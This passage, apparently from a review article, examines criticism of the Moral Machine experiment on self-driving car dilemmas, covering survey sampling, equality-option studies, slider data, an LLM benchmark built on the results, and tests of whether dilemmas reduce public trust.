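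Awad and Dsouza had helped train a decision-making system on the data a year before the 2018 disclaimers, and neither their blog post nor the reference list of the Nature paper mentions it. The disclaimers are still literally true, since nobody was proposing to put the data into real cars. But the kind of headline Awad later called clickbait is a fair summary of the 2017 paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote in a summary that the Moral Machine began as descriptive ethics and later inspired automated decision-making, which gets the order wrong. The automated system came out thirteen months before the Nature paper, and three people worked on both.

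### The case against settling ethics by survey

Lin's article in Forbes responded to complaints that the Moral Machine had too few participants from the developing world. He argued that more respondents do not necessarily help to determine what is ethical. People have believed that slavery should be permitted, but that did not make it right. Lin also called public attitudes "a necessary ingredient in practical policymaking", since it is difficult to carry out a policy that goes further than people will accept. This is very close to Awad's position, and Lin quotes him in support.

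*'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking* (Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin, 2019), a one-page letter to Nature, went further than the original Nature paper, which denied only that its data were the final word. "No basis" would rule out using the data even as a starting point or to break ties.

The angriest critic was John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, who said he had written his reply in a day and a half "in a fit of rage". Harris (2019), in *The moral status of so-called moral machines*, a talk at Oxford in June, compared the project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. His paper, *The Immoral Machine* (2019), attributes a four-step argument to the authors:

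1. Find out what "public morality" prefers.
2. Claim popular acceptance for those preferences, and persuade manufacturers and buyers that cars programmed accordingly have the best solutions.
3. Presume that the public's agreement gives moral licence.
4. Conclude that it is permissible to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them.

The first step in Harris's account is fair. Awad, Rahwan and Shariff all rejected the third, and the fourth does not follow without it. The account caricatures the Nature paper, although the paper's last paragraph gives Harris some excuse. The account fits the voting-based system better.

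Harris has a better argument about what counts as public morality. He borrows it from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who accepted that a community's morality matters but denied that popular opinion is the same thing. Harris points out that jurors must hear evidence from both sides and deliberate before reaching a verdict, while visitors to the Moral Machine only had to click. He would look for public morality in laws, court decisions and human rights conventions, which people have argued over for centuries. Harris disputes the study's description of public morality, so calling the study merely descriptive does not answer him. Awad and colleagues write of "public morality" and "social expectations", but they measured quick choices in a game, and the result on social status suggests that people do not always stand by such choices.

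Harris also argued that the authors had ignored the law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, rejecting their defence of necessity. Harris said that under this precedent, a driver who deliberately ran over a jaywalker to prevent a greater harm could face a murder charge. Shariff later conceded much of this to Sehgal. He said that if a car swerved and killed one person to save five, the company would be liable for the one death and get no credit for the five lives. He saw this as another case where the public might find the lawful choice wrong.

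Harris proposed that driverless cars should always put themselves and their passengers at risk rather than choose between groups of bystanders. He admitted that few people would want to own or ride in such a car, "but perhaps that's for the best". This is a real disagreement with Awad and his coauthors. In Rahwan's view, each person who stays away from a safer car because of its rules adds to the number of deaths, which counts against the rules. Harris was content for people to stay away until machines can take moral responsibility for themselves.

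## Objections to the dilemmas, and the experiments that tested them

Harris objected to treating visitors' clicks as public morality. Other critics thought the site asked the wrong questions or reached the wrong people, and some worried about its effect on the debate over self-driving cars. Awad and his coauthors answered most of these objections in print, and two of the disputes led to experiments.

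### Improbable crashes with certain outcomes

A Moral Machine crash can happen only if a car loses its brakes while driving too fast towards a crossing and the pedestrians stay where they are. Noah Goodall, a research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, told Scientific American that the scenarios were "plausible, but just barely". The scenarios also specify exactly who will die, while real cars have to act on uncertain information. The Moral Machine researchers had acknowledged this, but Aimee van Wynsberghe, a specialist in the ethics of technology at Delft, called it "a fatal shortcoming". She wanted to keep self-driving cars on dedicated highways, where they wouldn't need to make such calculations.

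Some engineers were ruder about the trolley problem. Awad and Dsouza quote an unnamed machine learning researcher who said it "wasn't critical even for trolleys", and an unnamed roboticist who called it "pure mental masturbation dressed up as moral philosophy".

Crashes like this occasionally happen. In 2014 a truck driver whose brakes had failed on a hill in Ithaca, New York, had to choose between hitting construction workers and a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) defend the simple scenarios as controlled experiments, without claiming that such crashes are common. They argue that realistic crashes would make it hard to separate the effects of different factors, and that the conclusions would apply only to those crashes. They add that even a single real case could badly damage public trust.

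The researchers' best reply is that self-driving cars distribute small risks all the time. Shariff gave Inside Science the example of a car choosing its position between a truck and a bicycle lane. If it keeps slightly closer to the bicycles, it is a little less likely to hit another vehicle and a little more likely to hit a cyclist. This hardly matters on any one trip, but over billions of trips it affects how many passengers and cyclists die. The researchers call this the statistical trolley problem.

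Awad and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs. Suppose that conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 of them passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both reduce the total to 20, but program A cuts deaths by about four fifths among passengers and three quarters among cyclists, while program B saves nearly all the passengers and only one cyclist. Cyclists could reasonably object to program B even if no car running it ever faced a choice between two groups of victims.

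Regulators have dealt with a similar problem before. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, point to bull bars, the heavy metal grilles on the front of some vehicles. Many regulators banned them because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other cars. The three also used the comparison in the title of a 2019 article, *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*.

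This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that self-driving cars raise no questions about whom to put at risk. It is a weaker defence of the Moral Machine's data, because the example doesn't mention anyone's age, sex, fitness or status, which most of the site's scenarios were about. The closest result is the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers, and a regulator couldn't use it to choose between programs A and B. Awad and colleagues concede that their data "do not solve" the statistical problem but call them a useful starting point. Nicholas Evans, who had criticised the paper's cutoff after three preferences, told Johnson he planned to use real transport data to estimate the chances of surviving different crashes.

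### Driving so that the dilemma never arises

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the important choice comes before the dilemma arises. He told Johnson that designers who can imagine such a dilemma should ask, "what prior decision should I have made to avoid this?" A car that slows down before a crossing doesn't need to rank pedestrians. Many Reddit users had made the same point when they asked why the car couldn't just stop.

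The Moral Machine's designers largely concede this. They deliberately left out the option of driving more slowly and stopping safely, because visitors could have used it to avoid the hard choices. They agree that speed and safe driving are "critically important issues" in the wider debate. But more cautious driving also takes time from passengers to make pedestrians safer. How much time passengers should lose is also an ethical question, and for most driving it is probably a more useful one to ask the public than the dilemmas.

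Some recent research moves in this direction. *Goodness behind a wheel* studies moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations, and *Morality on the road* uses short descriptions of low-stakes traffic situations. Both vary the driver's character, the action and its consequences. According to *Morality on the road*, most decisions by human and autonomous drivers are mundane, and an earlier experiment had found that these three factors interact differently when little is at stake. That finding is a problem for the statistical reply, which assumes that we can learn something about small risks from answers about certain death.

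### Questions the trolley problem crowds out

Bogost (2018), a professor of media studies and computing, argued against trolley problems in The Atlantic in March 2018, seven months before the Nature paper. He wrote that using them to guide engineering or policy leads to "incomplete and dangerous conclusions about the ethics of machines". In his view, the difference between a Waymo and an Uber might matter more than the difference between a human driver and a computer. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that month. Debating whom self-driving cars in general should save does little to show whether one company tests its cars less carefully than another.

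Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, starts from how the cars make decisions. She expected most of them to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting on incomplete information. The car can't observe the true state of the road, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A policy tells it which action to take given its belief. The best policy has the highest expected value of

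*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the immediate reward, *r*<sub>1</sub> is the reward one step later, and so on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The car updates its belief after each observation and chooses again.

A trolley problem describes this process poorly because it has one decision and a known outcome. Roff adds that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs on trolley cases, and that engineers would have to specify the right answer beforehand. A survey can't supply that answer because it measures only what people think.

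But somebody also has to choose the rewards. If the penalty for endangering a cyclist is small compared with that for endangering a passenger, the car may learn to behave like program B. Roff accepts that engineers must set priorities between conflicting objectives, but denies that this brings back the trolley problem. She and the researchers agree that the trade-offs exist, but disagree about whether stylised crashes help anyone think about them.

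Roff would rather discuss how self-driving cars might affect society. Deliveries by these cars might mostly benefit affluent customers and leave out poor neighbourhoods that already lack grocery shops. Cities might build overpasses or fences to keep pedestrians out of the cars' way. Shared cars might need surveillance to prevent harassment. In the conference talk *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, Zvolenszky (2025) says that how responsibility is shared, including in partly automated cars, has also been neglected. She calls the shift away from this question "a major loss" for society, policymaking and research.

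Bonnefon and colleagues admit that speakers on self-driving cars get asked about trolley problems whatever their topic, and that the subject "threatened to dominate the conversation". They reply that carmakers probably spend a tiny fraction of their resources on ethics, and that neglecting safety would badly hurt any company. They also think policymakers are less likely to overreact if they have better evidence of what citizens will accept. These points may be right, but they don't answer Roff and Bogost, who worried about what experts and the public discuss. Nobody in this exchange measured whether trolley problems displaced other topics or drew in people who would otherwise have ignored the ethics of cars.

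### A sample that chose itself

Most of the respondents were young men, and all had chosen to take part. The researchers reweighted the American answers, but reweighting can correct only for traits the survey recorded. For example, it can give more weight to the older women who took part, but their answers may differ from those of older women who would never visit such a site.

Another reply is that the national results correlate with independent measures. For example, respondents in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Such correlations are evidence that the data are not just random clicking, but much weaker evidence that the samples are representative. If young men everywhere exaggerated a preference by the same amount, every country's score would be wrong but the correlation would be the same.

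Awad and colleagues suggest that a policy of favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers would be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but might "stir anger" in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Respondents in all five countries favoured the law-abiding, though, and the differences between countries are modest. Some of those differences could come from who happened to hear about the website in each country.

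The best evidence that the sample did not determine the results comes from two critics, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. They put similar forced choices to American and British samples that were roughly representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and found preferences in the same directions as those of Moral Machine users.

### Letting people choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, dispute the descriptive claim that the results reveal how people want cars to treat others. They argue that someone who thinks a car should ignore sex cannot express that view in the Moral Machine, because every answer kills one group and saves the other.

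Their main study recruited about 3,000 people and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of a questionnaire. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. Of these, 1,129 had to say which group a car should kill and which it should save, for example men or women. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat both groups equally. The questions covered all nine of the Moral Machine's factors except humans against pets.

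When people had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when given that option. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Bigman and Gray write that their forced choices "closely match" the Moral Machine's results, but the preferences match only in direction, not in size. A split of 87.7% to 12.3% is a gap of 75 percentage points, while the Moral Machine's gap for age, one of its strongest effects, was 49 points. Its gap for sex was smaller. Direct questions about a general rule seem to produce more lopsided answers than pictures of crashes in which other details also vary.

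In their published reply, Awad and his coauthors object that the first two options mention killing while the equality option doesn't, which makes it sound kinder than it is. They suggest it could just as validly say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried to address this in a second study, of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and his coauthors point out that for half of the questions, support for the equality option was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. The wording clearly matters, but it can't account for majorities as large as those for sex and fitness.

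Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, and the other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

The reply's other argument is that visitors could express a belief in equality by ignoring a factor. Someone who doesn't care about age can decide each case by who is crossing legally, say, and will spare the younger group about half the time. If a share *q* of respondents did this and everyone else always spared the young, the preference effect for age would be

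*q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 − *q*.

The actual effect of 0.49 would then give *q* = 0.51, so the published result is compatible with about half of the respondents ignoring age altogether. It is not compatible with 80% of them doing so, because the effect could then be at most 0.20. The most likely explanation is that many people want a rule that ignores age but will save the child if they have to choose.

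Awad and his coauthors also released new data from the Moral Machine. After the 13 scenarios, visitors could set nine sliders to state their priorities directly. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment. The table compares the most common answers under the three methods.

| Factor | Moral Machine crashes | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with equality allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | more lives | more lives | more lives |
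| Age | younger | younger | equal |
| Law | legal crossers | legal crossers | equal |
| Status | higher status | equal | equal |
| Fitness | fit, weakly | equal | equal |
| Sex | women, weakly | equal | equal |
| Passengers or pedestrians | pedestrians, weakly | equal | equal |
| Swerving | staying on course, weakly | equal | equal |

The slider data, which come from 585,531 users, also have problems. Each slider started at the program's estimate of the user's preference, based on the crashes they had just judged, instead of in the middle. For at least one factor, only 190,862 users moved the slider, so about two thirds left it at the estimate. An analysis of only the users who had moved each slider gave similar results, though the starting position may have influenced those users too. The age slider also had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, a starker contrast than Bigman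 and Gray's question, which compared children with elderly people.

Both teams' evidence shows that people want cars to save more lives and, when given the option to say so, don't want them to consider sex, fitness or status. The teams still disagree mainly about age. Awad and his coauthors had predicted a strong backlash against the German ban on distinguishing people by age, but Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many Americans and Britons would support the ban, at least until a car killed a child.

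Researchers are still comparing forced choices with dilemmas that offer more options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave people either two responses to a moral dilemma or those two plus a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. The experiment had 31 participants, 24 of them women, and is too small to show much about public opinion.

Others have turned the original results into a standard for artificial intelligence. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers put 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios to language models and calculated the nine preference effects for each model. They measured its alignment with people as the distance

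√((*m*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (*m*<sub>9</sub> − *h*<sub>9</sub>)²),

where *m* stands for the model's effects and *h* for the human ones. Other things being equal, a model that values executives and homeless people the same will get a worse score than one that shares the visitors' bias, although the visitors rejected that bias on the sliders.

### Do the dilemmas put people off self-driving cars?

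The project would defeat its own purpose if reading about self-driving cars that choose whom to harm frightened people away from safer cars. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this with 400 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and 369 of them finished the survey. Participants read three dilemmas about self-driving cars and answered four questions about their attitudes to the cars. The order of the two tasks was random, so half answered the questions before seeing any dilemmas. The main analysis covers the 264 people who had never heard of such dilemmas, 132 in each group.

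The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is more favourable. The last column shows how strongly the data support "no effect" over "some effect". For example, a value of 2.2 means that if the two were equally probable beforehand, no effect is now 2.2 times as probable as some effect.

| Attitude | Dilemmas first | Questions first | Odds for no effect |
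|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about the cars | 3.4–4.2 | 3.9–4.5 | 2.2 |
| Would buy one | 2.7–3.3 | 2.8–3.4 | 6.7 |
| Expects them to be safe | 3.6–4.3 | 3.4–4.1 | 7.4 |
| Not afraid of them | 3.3–3.9 | 3.5–4.1 | 5.8 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers also compared all 369 participants by how much they had already heard about the dilemmas. After controlling for demographics and love of technology, they found almost no relationship, except that people who had heard more expected the cars to be slightly safer.

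The experiment is good evidence against a large and immediate effect on safety expectations or willingness to buy. It is weaker evidence against an effect on excitement, which was about 0.4 points lower among people who read the dilemmas first. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference is between a fall of 0.9 points and a rise of 0.1. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* cites the experiment in answer to the worry that dilemmas reduce trust, but none of the four questions mentioned trust. Reading three short dilemmas is also very different from seeing months of headlines about whom cars should kill, or news of a real death.

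The three authors had a stake in the outcome, because a clear drop would have counted against their own project. Their stake doesn't invalidate a randomised comparison, but they chose the materials, the questions and the sample size, and a small study is more likely to miss a real effect. Their conclusion that discussing the dilemmas "is unlikely to sow fear and distrust in the public mind" needs a larger test by people without that stake.

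Later work shows that people are wary of machines making these decisions. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, one with 254 people in which the dilemma involved sacrificing pedestrians, and one with 269 in which it involved sacrificing the driver. In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. But because every participant considered a dilemma, the experiments can't show whether doing so made them less willing to trust the car.
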